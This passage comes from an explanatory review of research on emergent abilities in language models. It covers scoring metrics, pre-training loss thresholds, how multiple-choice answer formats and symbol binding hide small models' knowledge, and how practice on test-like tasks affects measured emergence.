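Loss and the Brier score both improve greatly because the larger model is no longer confidently wrong. That may be useful, but it isn't progress toward answering the questions. When a continuous score improves while accuracy stays at chance, the small models may be learning the subject or may only be becoming less overconfident. Checking whether the correct option becomes more probable relative to the incorrect ones would distinguish the two.

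*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, since others persist under continuous scores.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

The p^L argument barely applies to MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer and colleagues instead classify multiple-choice accuracy as a discontinuous score, because each question's score flips from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes more probable than any other. But MMLU averages about 14,000 questions, so if their scores flip at widely different model sizes, the average will rise gradually. The average jumps only if many scores flip within a narrow range of sizes, and the scoring rule alone does not explain why they would.

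In later work, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined what happens on individual questions. They used five families of open models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For several families they included snapshots saved partway through training, which gave them many different amounts of compute. They then followed the calculation that turns a model's raw output into an accuracy score:

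1. The model gives the correct answer a log-probability, measured against everything else it could have written.
2. Exponentiating turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share among them.
4. The tester gives a 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and a 0 otherwise. To get the Brier score, the tester uses the shares of all the options instead.

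At each step, they measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. A correlation of 1 would mean that more compute always gave a higher score on that question. The table shows the results for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science exam questions.

| Score | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | about 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | about 90% |
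| Share among the options | about 40% |
| Brier score | about 40% |
| Accuracy | lower still |

The second step makes no difference because the correlation depends only on the order of the scores, which exponentiating preserves. The correlation falls sharply at the third step, when the wrong options enter the calculation. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The scores came out in the expected order at least 82% of the time across all the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that the researchers checked.

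This invented example shows the effect on a single question. Four models of increasing size give these probabilities to the correct answer, a tempting wrong answer and two other wrong answers. The remaining probability goes to text that isn't among the options.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Tempting wrong answer | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
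| Each other wrong answer | 0.045 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.00 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Correct answer's share | 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct answer gains probability with every increase in size, and the loss falls steadily. But the tempting answer gains probability too and remains more probable than the correct one in the first three models, so accuracy is zero until the fourth. The Brier score gets worse from the first model to the second, although the correct answer becomes twice as probable.

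The Brier score is continuous, so a small change in the probabilities never produces a sudden change in the score. But it does not restore predictability, because it still depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. On ARC Challenge, it followed compute about as closely as the correct answer's share of the probability did. The two papers by Schaeffer and colleagues are compatible on this point, because a metric can remove a sharp jump without making the result predictable.

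Even the correct answer's share does not determine accuracy. A share above 50% guarantees a correct response, but a share of 40% on a four-option question does not. The model is right if the other three options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 50%. If the correct answer had a 40% share on every question, accuracy on the test could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

These effects also don't necessarily cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another doesn't affect accuracy if neither is close to the correct answer in probability, but it can turn a wrong answer into a right one if the option losing probability was just ahead of the correct answer. A forecast of accuracy would therefore have to track the probability of each wrong option on each question, not just the average.

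The 2024 results offer some hope for such forecasts, because the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rose together as compute grew. This suggests that the wrong options may have trends of their own. But among questions with the same probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers left open whether anyone could extrapolate those trends accurately.

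## Is the threshold set by model size or by training loss?

The size at which models begin to perform better than chance differs between model families, which suggests that size is partly a proxy for another factor. Pre-training loss is an obvious candidate because it depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with the same loss have the same abilities, regardless of size.

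### Models of different sizes with the same loss

They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively. All three shared the same design, tokenizer and corpus, which contained four times as much English as Chinese. They saved a snapshot of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on twelve tasks.

| Kind of task | English | Chinese | Score as loss falls |
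|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Improves from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Improves from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Improves from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Improves from the start |
| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until loss reaches about 2.2 |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K in translation | At chance until loss reaches about 2.2 |

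When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve for each task. Plotting scores against training compute gave separate curves on most tasks, so loss predicted a model's score better than compute did.

On the exams and maths problems, scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so the curves bend there rather than jump vertically. Du and colleagues suspect that these four tasks are harder than the others. RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples, but it provides a passage where the model can look for the answer.

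The GSM8K maths scores may have risen slightly before the bend. A rank correlation of −1 between loss and score would mean that every fall in loss came with a higher score. The correlation was −0.996 for TriviaQA, −0.80 for MMLU and −0.975 for GSM8K. If the early GSM8K scores had varied only by chance, the correlation should have been closer to MMLU's. The models were probably getting slightly better at maths all along, but their scores stayed near zero because only fully correct answers counted.

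A snapshot from the middle of a run misses the end of training, when developers usually improve the model by making smaller and smaller adjustments to its parameters. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models from scratch, each through a complete schedule, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Models with equal loss again scored about the same.

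All 28 models stayed close to chance on the exams and maths problems. None was trained with more than 9·10²¹ FLOP, so a compute threshold of 10²² FLOP would explain this result equally well. Models with 1.5 billion parameters were still at chance after 500 billion tokens, but Du and colleagues report that all three sizes in the longer runs, including 1.5 billion, began to improve once loss fell below 2.2. Since the smallest models improved with the same number of parameters, parameter count can't by itself have set the threshold.

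They also checked two other model families, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. Models of different sizes again mostly followed one curve, except for the largest LLaMA early in training. But they could not test the threshold on either family, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU and Meta had not published LLaMA's MMLU scores during training. The figure of 2.2 therefore comes from a single corpus and tokenizer.

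### Does the bend survive a continuous score?

Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates apparent jumps, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both measures still showed a turning point as loss fell. Du and colleagues did not try a continuous score on the maths problems, where exact-match scoring is more likely to hide early progress.

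The Brier score was already improving before the turning point, but a model can improve it just by becoming less overconfident, and this holds with four options too. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one letter, regardless of the question. It is right a quarter of the time, for a Brier score of 0. Otherwise it loses one point for the letter it chose and another for the correct letter it rejected. Its average is

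0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5

A model that gives every letter 25% scores the same on every question:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The Brier score has halved, yet both models would get 25% of the questions right. Du and colleagues conclude that guessing gives a score of 0.75 and that improvements at scores above that should not count.

That rule is slightly too strict, because a model that is always certain and right 40% of the time does better than chance but has a Brier score of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The probability assigned to the correct option is a better check, because it averages 25% for both models that perform at chance and 40% for the overconfident one. In the experiment, both this probability and accuracy stayed at chance until loss approached the threshold, so the early improvement in the Brier score probably came from less extreme guesses.

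Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues had smoothed out with the Brier score. They suspect that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, because the smallest model's score on one task is otherwise too low. Guessing would then score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. If they are right about the division, the smooth curves mostly show smaller models becoming less overconfident.

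### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Wei and colleagues' earlier definition used model size instead of loss. The new definition still allows for size thresholds, because larger models reach a lower loss when trained on the same amount of text, but the threshold size depends on that amount.

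The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how much. For N parameters and D training tokens, the constants they fitted give

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.1. Solving for N, the number of parameters, gives the smallest model that can reach this loss with a given amount of text.

| Training tokens | Smallest model that reaches a loss of 2.1 |
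|---|---|
| 100 billion | 126 billion parameters |
| 300 billion | 10.6 billion |
| 1 trillion | 3.5 billion |
| 3 trillion | 2.0 billion |
| 15 trillion | 1.3 billion |

The loss of 2.1 is an invented value that puts the threshold near ten billion parameters for GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The rows for several trillion tokens also extrapolate well beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, so the exact sizes are unreliable. But the same ability could plausibly have a threshold of ten billion parameters in 2020 and a few billion for models trained on more text. More text has diminishing returns, though, and some models are too small to reach a loss of 2.1 with any amount of it. With fewer than about 52 billion tokens, no model of any size would reach that loss.

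LLaMA is the best-known example of a smaller model catching up with larger ones. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the seven-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, far more than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for a model that size. The table compares two LLaMA models with GPT-3 and PaLM. The losses are predicted from the formula above, not measured.

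| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Predicted loss | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15·10²³ | 2.00 | 43.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8·10²² | 2.02 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.0·10²² | 2.05 | 35.1 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 780 billion | 3.7·10²² | 2.06 | 25.4 |

LLaMA-13B slightly outscored the largest GPT-3 model, though it had less than a thirteenth of the parameters and used about a quarter of the compute. The formula predicts almost the same loss for both, which fits the loss-based account. It predicts a higher loss, 2.09, for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

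The last two rows fit less well, because LLaMA-7B and the smallest PaLM are similar in size, amount of training text, compute and predicted loss, but only LLaMA-7B is above chance on MMLU. The formula treats all text as equal, and the two models were trained on different text. Touvron and colleagues removed duplicate lines and low-quality pages from LLaMA's web data and discarded pages that did not resemble those cited on Wikipedia. They also changed the network's design and split every number into single digits. Du and colleagues credit both the additional tokens and the better filtering for LLaMA-13B's success against GPT-3, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more training.

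Size still mattered within the LLaMA family. The 7B and 13B models were trained on the same amount of the same data, and the larger one scored nearly twelve points higher.

### Equal loss on different text

A loss threshold of 2.2 can't be carried over to another model family, because loss is an average per token and so depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If the total loss on a passage is 60, the average is 2.0 with a tokenizer that splits the passage into 30 tokens and 2.5 with one that splits it into 24. The corpus matters too, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Du and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest comparing models on a shared text, with a correction for the tokenizer.

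Even on a shared text, models with equal loss can have very different abilities. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 snapshots to find out what changes the relation between general loss and loss on the correct answers to test questions. Within one training setup, the two losses followed this formula:

L_test ≈ K × (L_general − E_general)^κ + E_test

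The two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training corpus moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it only a little, and changing the model's size, input length or training algorithm settings hardly moved it.

Two of their Llama-type models each had 417 million parameters and had been trained on about eight billion tokens. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a more general collection.

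| | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on five general text collections | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Loss on correct MMLU answers | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| Loss on correct HellaSwag answers | 3.02 | 2.95 |

A loss of 2.24 corresponds to a probability of about 11%, and a loss of 5.33 to about 0.5%. The model trained on educational text was therefore far better at predicting MMLU answers, although it was no better at predicting text on average and slightly worse on HellaSwag. Average loss evidently does not indicate which kinds of text a model predicts well.

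These results are for loss on the correct answers, not accuracy. One model never beat chance on ARC Challenge, although its loss on the answers followed the formula throughout. So the results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues support the idea that models with equal loss have equal ability when trained on the same data, but they don't confirm a threshold in accuracy.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found a similar gap in models trained further on a new language. They continued training Llama 2 13B on Basque, either alone or with 20% English mixed in. The two versions ended with nearly the same loss on Basque text, 1.04 with English and 1.03 without, but the version with English scored 42.5% on Basque multiple-choice tests and the other scored 35.2%. With Llama 2 7B, the version with English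 suddenly gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000. The version without English made no such jump, though the two loss curves looked much alike.

The models trained only on Basque had become worse at learning from examples in the prompt. Elhady and colleagues measured this with puzzles that contain no language. In one, the prompt gives three lists of numbers, each followed by its largest number, and the model has to give the largest number in a fourth list. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 47.8% of the puzzles after training with English and 29.4% after training without it. Most of the decline occurred in the first few training steps, long before accuracy on the Basque tests diverged. Including English in only the first tenth of training prevented most of the loss in Basque scores.

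### Equal loss on the same text

Recent work often treats the relation between loss and ability as reliable if the training data stay fixed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call it the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss) and use it to judge designs for large models from experiments on small ones. There are exceptions, several of which involve reasoning.

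The clearest evidence that training loss does not fully determine reasoning ability comes from mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks (experts), and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts therefore increases the total number of parameters but hardly changes the computation per token. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained many such models on the same 125 billion tokens. When they added experts and kept the number used per token constant, pre-training loss always fell, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose. GSM8K scores improved only up to a point, after which a lower pre-training loss sometimes came with worse scores. Among models with identical training loss, those that did more computation per token reasoned better.

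Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) had similarly found in *Mixture of Parrots* that as they added experts, models kept getting better at memorizing but stopped getting better at reasoning. They also proved that a model with experts of a certain width cannot solve some graph problems, however many experts it has, while a slightly wider ordinary model can solve them easily. Lowering the loss by storing more facts may therefore do little to improve reasoning.

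Du and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models from their claim, so these results limit its scope without contradicting it. But Nakamura and colleagues produced a similar gap between memorizing and reasoning by changing the learning rate or the initial parameters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no such effect from training settings, perhaps because they did not test multi-step maths.

Ordinary models with similar pre-training loss can also perform differently on later tasks, as *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) shows. It compares models of the same size and design that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero during training. In three of the five groups of models, some models with lower loss did worse on the later tasks than models with higher loss.

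An earlier experiment suggests that size can matter even when loss is equal. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on simplified text until the loss was almost as low as possible. Larger models then did better on later tasks than smaller ones with practically the same loss. Du and colleagues reply that real language models are far from the lowest possible loss, and that Liu and colleagues trained their models further on each task, whereas the models in Du's study answered from a prompt. Both differences are substantial, so the experiment is weak evidence against a loss threshold on MMLU.

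### Does a loss threshold explain the rise?

A loss threshold explains part of what was puzzling about size thresholds. It implies that model families trained on different amounts of text should start to score above chance at different sizes, and that a small model should be able to catch up through longer training. But the loss curve has no break at 2.2, so the threshold mostly replaces the question of why MMLU scores start to rise at a certain size with the question of why they start to rise at a certain loss.

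Berti and colleagues object that the evidence for the loss threshold is only correlational. They suspect that a common cause, such as a change in how the model represents what it has learned, both lowers the loss and produces the ability. The Basque experiment supports their caution by showing that a model can reach a low loss without gaining the ability.

One proposed mechanism is limited capacity. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) studies models trained on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. According to Berti and colleagues' account of the paper, a model uses its capacity for whatever reduces its loss most, which for a small model is the web text. As the model grows, using more capacity for web text reduces the loss less and less, until learning the biographies reduces it more and the model starts to memorize them. In theory,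 doubling the number of parameters more than halves how often a fact must appear for the model to learn it.

Under this mechanism, model size matters more than the loss-based definition suggests. When the biographies made up too small a share of the training text, the models memorized almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The amount of training needed to learn them grew exponentially as that share shrank, so for rare facts, longer training on the same mixture may be a poor substitute for more parameters.

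## Do small models lack the knowledge or the answer format?

The MMLU scores behind the ten-billion-parameter figure come from tests that required models to answer with a letter. A model that can identify the right option but can't match it to its letter scores about 25%, the same as a model that can do neither. Researchers can partly distinguish these cases by asking the same questions without letters.

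### One question in two formats

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way of testing language models and illustrates the two common formats with a school science question about what Earth's core is mostly made of.

| | Multiple-choice format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | The question, a list (A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma, D. quartz) and "Answer:" | The question and "Answer:" |
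| What the tester compares | The probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D | The probabilities of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" |
| Correct answer | B | iron |

In the cloze format, the prompt omits the list of answer options. The tester adds each option separately after "Answer:" and takes the most probable one as the model's answer.

This raises a problem when the options differ in length. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer usually gets a lower probability than a short one, even if it is correct. Gu and colleagues compare four scoring rules, where P(a | q) is the probability of answer a after question q:

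- No correction: ln P(a | q)
- Per token: ln P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
- Per character: ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a
- Relative to the answer alone: ln [P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:")]

The last rule measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. It helps when the correct option is a phrase that a model would rarely write, such as "whirlpool bath" instead of "bathtub".

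In this invented example, a model compares two answers to the question about Earth's core. The character counts include the space before each answer.

| | "rock" | "iron and nickel" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the question | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Probability after "Answer:" alone | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| No correction | −3.91 | −5.30 |
| Per token (1 and 3 tokens) | −3.91 | −1.77 |
| Per character (5 and 16 characters) | −0.78 | −0.33 |
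| Relative to the answer alone | 3.00 | 6.21 |

The higher number wins, so the model's answer is "rock" without a correction and "iron and nickel" under each of the other rules.

The choice of scoring rule can double a model's score. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B scores 20.2% without a correction and 40.4% when each answer's probability is measured relative to its probability without the question. Scoring per character also raises some models' results on yes-or-no questions, but only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no". On MMLU, however, scores under the four rules differ by at most four points for each of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested, and every model beats chance under all four.

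### What the letter format hides

All 15 models are base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and each was given five solved examples. The table gives MMLU scores for 13 of them, with the cloze answers scored per character.

| Model | Letters (%) | Cloze (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.2 | 33.6 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4 | 37.7 |
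| OLMo-7B | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8 | 60.7 |

The two Pythia models show how the letter format can hide gains in knowledge. The larger model is nearly seven times the size of the smaller one, but with letters it does no better, and both are at chance. In the cloze format, the larger model scores 6.6 points higher.

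The difference is larger on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Falcon-7B gets 25.3% right when it answers with a letter and 80.6% in the cloze format. It evidently has much of the knowledge the questions require but can't express it as a letter.

These differences are far larger than those caused by small changes in wording. When Gu and colleagues varied the punctuation, the wording and three of the five solved examples on ARC-Easy and two other tests, the average score across versions stayed within 1.4 points of the original.

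Small models can answer multiple-choice questions by letter. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scores 40.4%. Qwen2-0.5B, with half a billion, scores 45.3%, slightly above the 43.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for the largest GPT-3, which is 350 times its size.

Gu and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B-0424, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, at many points during its training. At first its cloze score on MMLU was above chance while its letter score was not. After about 400 billion training tokens, the letter score began to rise and then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. The model had the same number of parameters throughout. Training seven billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes about 1.7·10²² FLOP, close to the 10²² that Wei and Tay gave as the threshold for MMLU.

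That agreement is probably a coincidence. The original OLMo-7B, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, used about six times as much compute but scores only 28.3% with letters. Since the two models are the same size, the difference must come from the training text or another part of training. The Allen Institute announced that the newer model scored 24 points higher on MMLU. Gu and colleagues measured a 26-point rise in the letter score between the two models but only a two-point rise in the cloze score, so much of the improvement was probably in using the answer format.

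### How a missing skill could produce a jump

A simple formula shows how this could create a threshold. Let s be the share of questions on which a model would choose the right option, and b the share on which it can match its choice to the letter. If it names a random letter the rest of the time, then

letter score = b × s + (1 − b) × 25%

Here are five invented models of increasing size:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
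|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the right option (s) | 30% | 34% | 38% | 42% | 46% |
| Can match it to the letter (b) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Letter score | 25% | 25% | 26.3% | 40.3% | 46% |

Knowledge grows by four points each time, but the letter score stays almost flat and then rises by 14 points in one step. This jump could occur on MMLU and would remain under a continuous score such as the probability of the correct letter, unlike a jump caused by exact-match scoring of long answers.

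The formula is too simple for strong models. Llama 2 7B scores higher when it answers with letters than in the cloze format, which would require b to exceed 100%. Once a model can use a lettered list, having all the options in the prompt apparently helps it choose.

### Matching an answer to its letter

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this skill symbol binding. As an example, they gave the largest GPT-3 model a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order. It answered A, for pizza. When they put French beans first and pizza last, it still answered A.

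To measure the skill, they showed the model each question with its options in every possible order, which gives 24 versions for four options. They then calculated the share of versions in which the model chose its most frequent option. A model that chooses the same option wherever it appears scores 100%, even if that option is wrong. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option is labeled A in 6 of the 24 versions. The measure therefore tests symbol binding separately from knowledge.

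On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. The largest GPT-3 did better, but only about half as well as Codex and the largest InstructGPT. OpenAI had made both by training that GPT-3 model further, Codex on computer code and InstructGPT to follow instructions. Accuracy showed the same pattern. The table compares each model's letter-format score with its best cloze score on OpenBookQA, StoryCloze (a test of choosing story endings) and RACE-m (a reading exam for middle-school students).

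| | GPT-3, cloze | GPT-3, letters | Codex, cloze | Codex, letters | InstructGPT, cloze | InstructGPT, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| StoryCloze | 76.4 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 97.4 | 82.4 | 97.6 |
| RACE-m | 57.2 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 89.2 | 66.8 | 89.6 |

GPT-3 did better without letters on all three tests, while the other two models did far better with them. So further training taught a model of the same size to use letters. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code helps because programs constantly use labels to refer to items, as in a numbered list. But a version of GPT-2 trained on code showed no notable improvement.

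In 2022, size seemed to matter too. Curie, a smaller version of InstructGPT, scored close to 25% on the reordering test despite similar training. Gu and colleagues note that in HELM, a large 2022 comparison of models, only a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model could fully use the letter format. Models no longer need to be that large, as Qwen2-0.5B's MMLU score shows.

The GPT-3 results also suggest that the original MMLU scores understate even the largest model's knowledge. If the letter format lowered the OpenBookQA score of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters by 16 points, it may well have lowered the model's MMLU score too.

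### Choosing and naming inside the model

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed a test that requires almost no knowledge. The model is told that corn is yellow, then asked what color corn is and given four lettered colors to choose from. Every model they tested could write "yellow" without the list, so any failure with the list had to come from the format.

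They ran this test on snapshots of a base model, OLMo 0724 7B. Its accuracy rose from nearly chance to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, although some of these snapshots still did poorly on harder tests. If each step covered about four million tokens, the jump came after 320 to 400 billion tokens, roughly when the similar model studied by Gu and colleagues became able to answer MMLU questions by letter. At first the correct letter was only slightly more probable than the others, which is enough for full accuracy, and the gap widened with further training.

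Most of the finished models did well on the color test but much worse on MMLU, so their remaining errors there came mainly from the difficulty of the questions rather than from the answer letters.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that produce the answer letter. They ran a model on two versions of a question, with the correct option in different positions, and copied its internal state at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In the instruction-tuned OLMo model, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 was enough to switch the answer letter. Layers 26 and 29 then made that letter much more probable. Only a few attention heads, which carry information between tokens, accounted for most of these effects.

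When the options had the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, the OLMo model took an additional step. It first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the input, and switched to the correct label only at layer 29.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found evidence that a model selects an answer before it selects the letter for that answer. They studied two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, on ARC-Easy and a version of the color test. They trained a simple classifier for each position in the input to predict the model's answer from its internal state.

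Right after the last option, the classifier could already predict which option the model would choose. Shuffling the letters while leaving the options in place tested whether this signal represented the option or its letter. The classifier could still identify the position of the chosen option, but not its letter. In the last few tokens before the answer, it could identify the letter but not the position. The models thus appear to choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards.

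When Wong and colleagues replaced the model's internal state right after the last option with the state from a different version of the question, the answer hardly changed. Replacing it at the final token before the answer had a strong effect. The earlier state contains information about the choice, but the model may not use it in the form that the classifier detected.

Both experiments on internal states examined models that could already answer with letters. They show that these models choose an answer and name its letter in separate steps, so a weaker model could plausibly do the first and fail at the second. The direct evidence that weak models do this is the gap between their cloze and letter scores.

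### Do other demands hide small models' abilities?

Symbol binding is one example of how a test can miss an ability because it also requires another skill. Psychologists know this problem from studying children. Infants of six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such extra demands hurt small language models more than large ones.

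They tested 13 base models from five families, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each of four abilities, they compared a test with few extra demands to a more demanding one.

| Ability | Less demanding test | More demanding test | Does the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of given answers | Write the answer | Yes (p = 0.009) |
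| Solving trick questions | Compare the correct answer with the intuitive one | Write the answer | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read off the word's probability | Ask which word comes next | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Recognizing grammatical sentences | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which is more correct, 1 or 2 | Yes (p = 0.046) |

One digit pattern has the rows 593, 892, 197 and 847, 143, 542, followed by 122, 527 and a blank. The middle digit stays the same within a row, the first digits of each row are 1, 5 and 8 in some order, and the last digits are 2, 3 and 7 in some order, so the answer is 823. One test requires the model to write 823, while a less demanding one checks whether it assigns 823 a higher probability than the other answer choices.

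Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots from the training of OLMo 7B on the digit patterns and on predicting the last word. On both tasks, the model showed ability earlier in training when the test was less demanding. The probability it gave the correct last word rose quickly and levelled off, while its performance when asked for that word improved more gradually.

The grammar test is the closest to MMLU, because the model has to connect a sentence to its label. When asked to choose between sentences 1 and 2, no Pythia or OLMo model of any size did much better than chance. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences generally gave better results. But the evidence that the gap between the two methods shrinks with size is weakest for this test. The p-value of 0.046 would not be significant after correcting for four such tests, and the gap hardly changed for Pythia and OLMo.

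The results for digit patterns and trick questions have a different weakness. Guessing could explain some of the gap between how often small models choose the right answer and how often they write it. Random guessing scores well above zero when the answers are given, but it almost never produces the right answer when the model has to write its own. One trick question asks for the price of a coat if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. The correct answer is $1.50, and the intuitive one is $3. Small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the intuitive one, but they gave unrelated answers much higher probabilities than either. Choosing correctly between the two is therefore poor evidence that they could solve the problem.

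The word-prediction and grammar comparisons don't have this problem, because both tests in each pair use the same kind of score. Together with the MMLU results, they support the view that the model size at which an ability appears depends partly on what else the test requires.

### What if every model gets the same practice?

If unfamiliarity with the test holds small models back, practice should lower the threshold. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examine this idea in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test when deciding how to train a model, such as adding exam-style questions to the training text. They distinguish this from training on the actual test questions and do not consider it malpractice, but it makes comparisons unfair because some models have had much more practice than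 others.

As a remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give every model the same further training on similar tasks before testing it. Without this training, newer models appear to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same amount of compute, and only models trained with a lot of compute reach high accuracy. With it, they find that old and new models follow the same scaling law, and that accuracy starts to rise at a much smaller scale.

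They report that most apparent cases of emergence disappear in this way, including some that the choice of metric could not explain. This matters for MMLU because Du and colleagues found that scores still had a flat stretch when they measured the probability of the correct option. A continuous score can't measure a model's knowledge if the model doesn't connect that knowledge to the answer letters, but practice can teach it to make the connection.

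Their finding also fits two older results. In 2020, UnifiedQA, which was trained on other question-answering tests, scored 43.7% on MMLU with three billion parameters. The two versions of OLMo-7B differed greatly in their letter scores but hardly at all in their cloze scores, as expected if the newer one's training data included more questions in the letter format.

However, practice on exam-style questions may do more than teach the format. The questions also contain facts, and training on them may help a model retrieve what it has already learned. A lower threshold after practice therefore doesn't prove that the missing skill was symbol binding. Practice also doesn't help every small model equally. RoBERTa and ALBERT stayed below 28% on MMLU even after training on question-answering data.

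### Is the cloze format a fair test?

Natural wording doesn't explain why Pythia-1B beats chance on MMLU in the cloze format. If the correct options were more natural English than the wrong ones, a small model could favor them without knowing much. Scoring each option by how much the question raises its probability removes any advantage the option has without the question. Pythia-1B scores 32.3% with this correction, compared with 29.5% without it.

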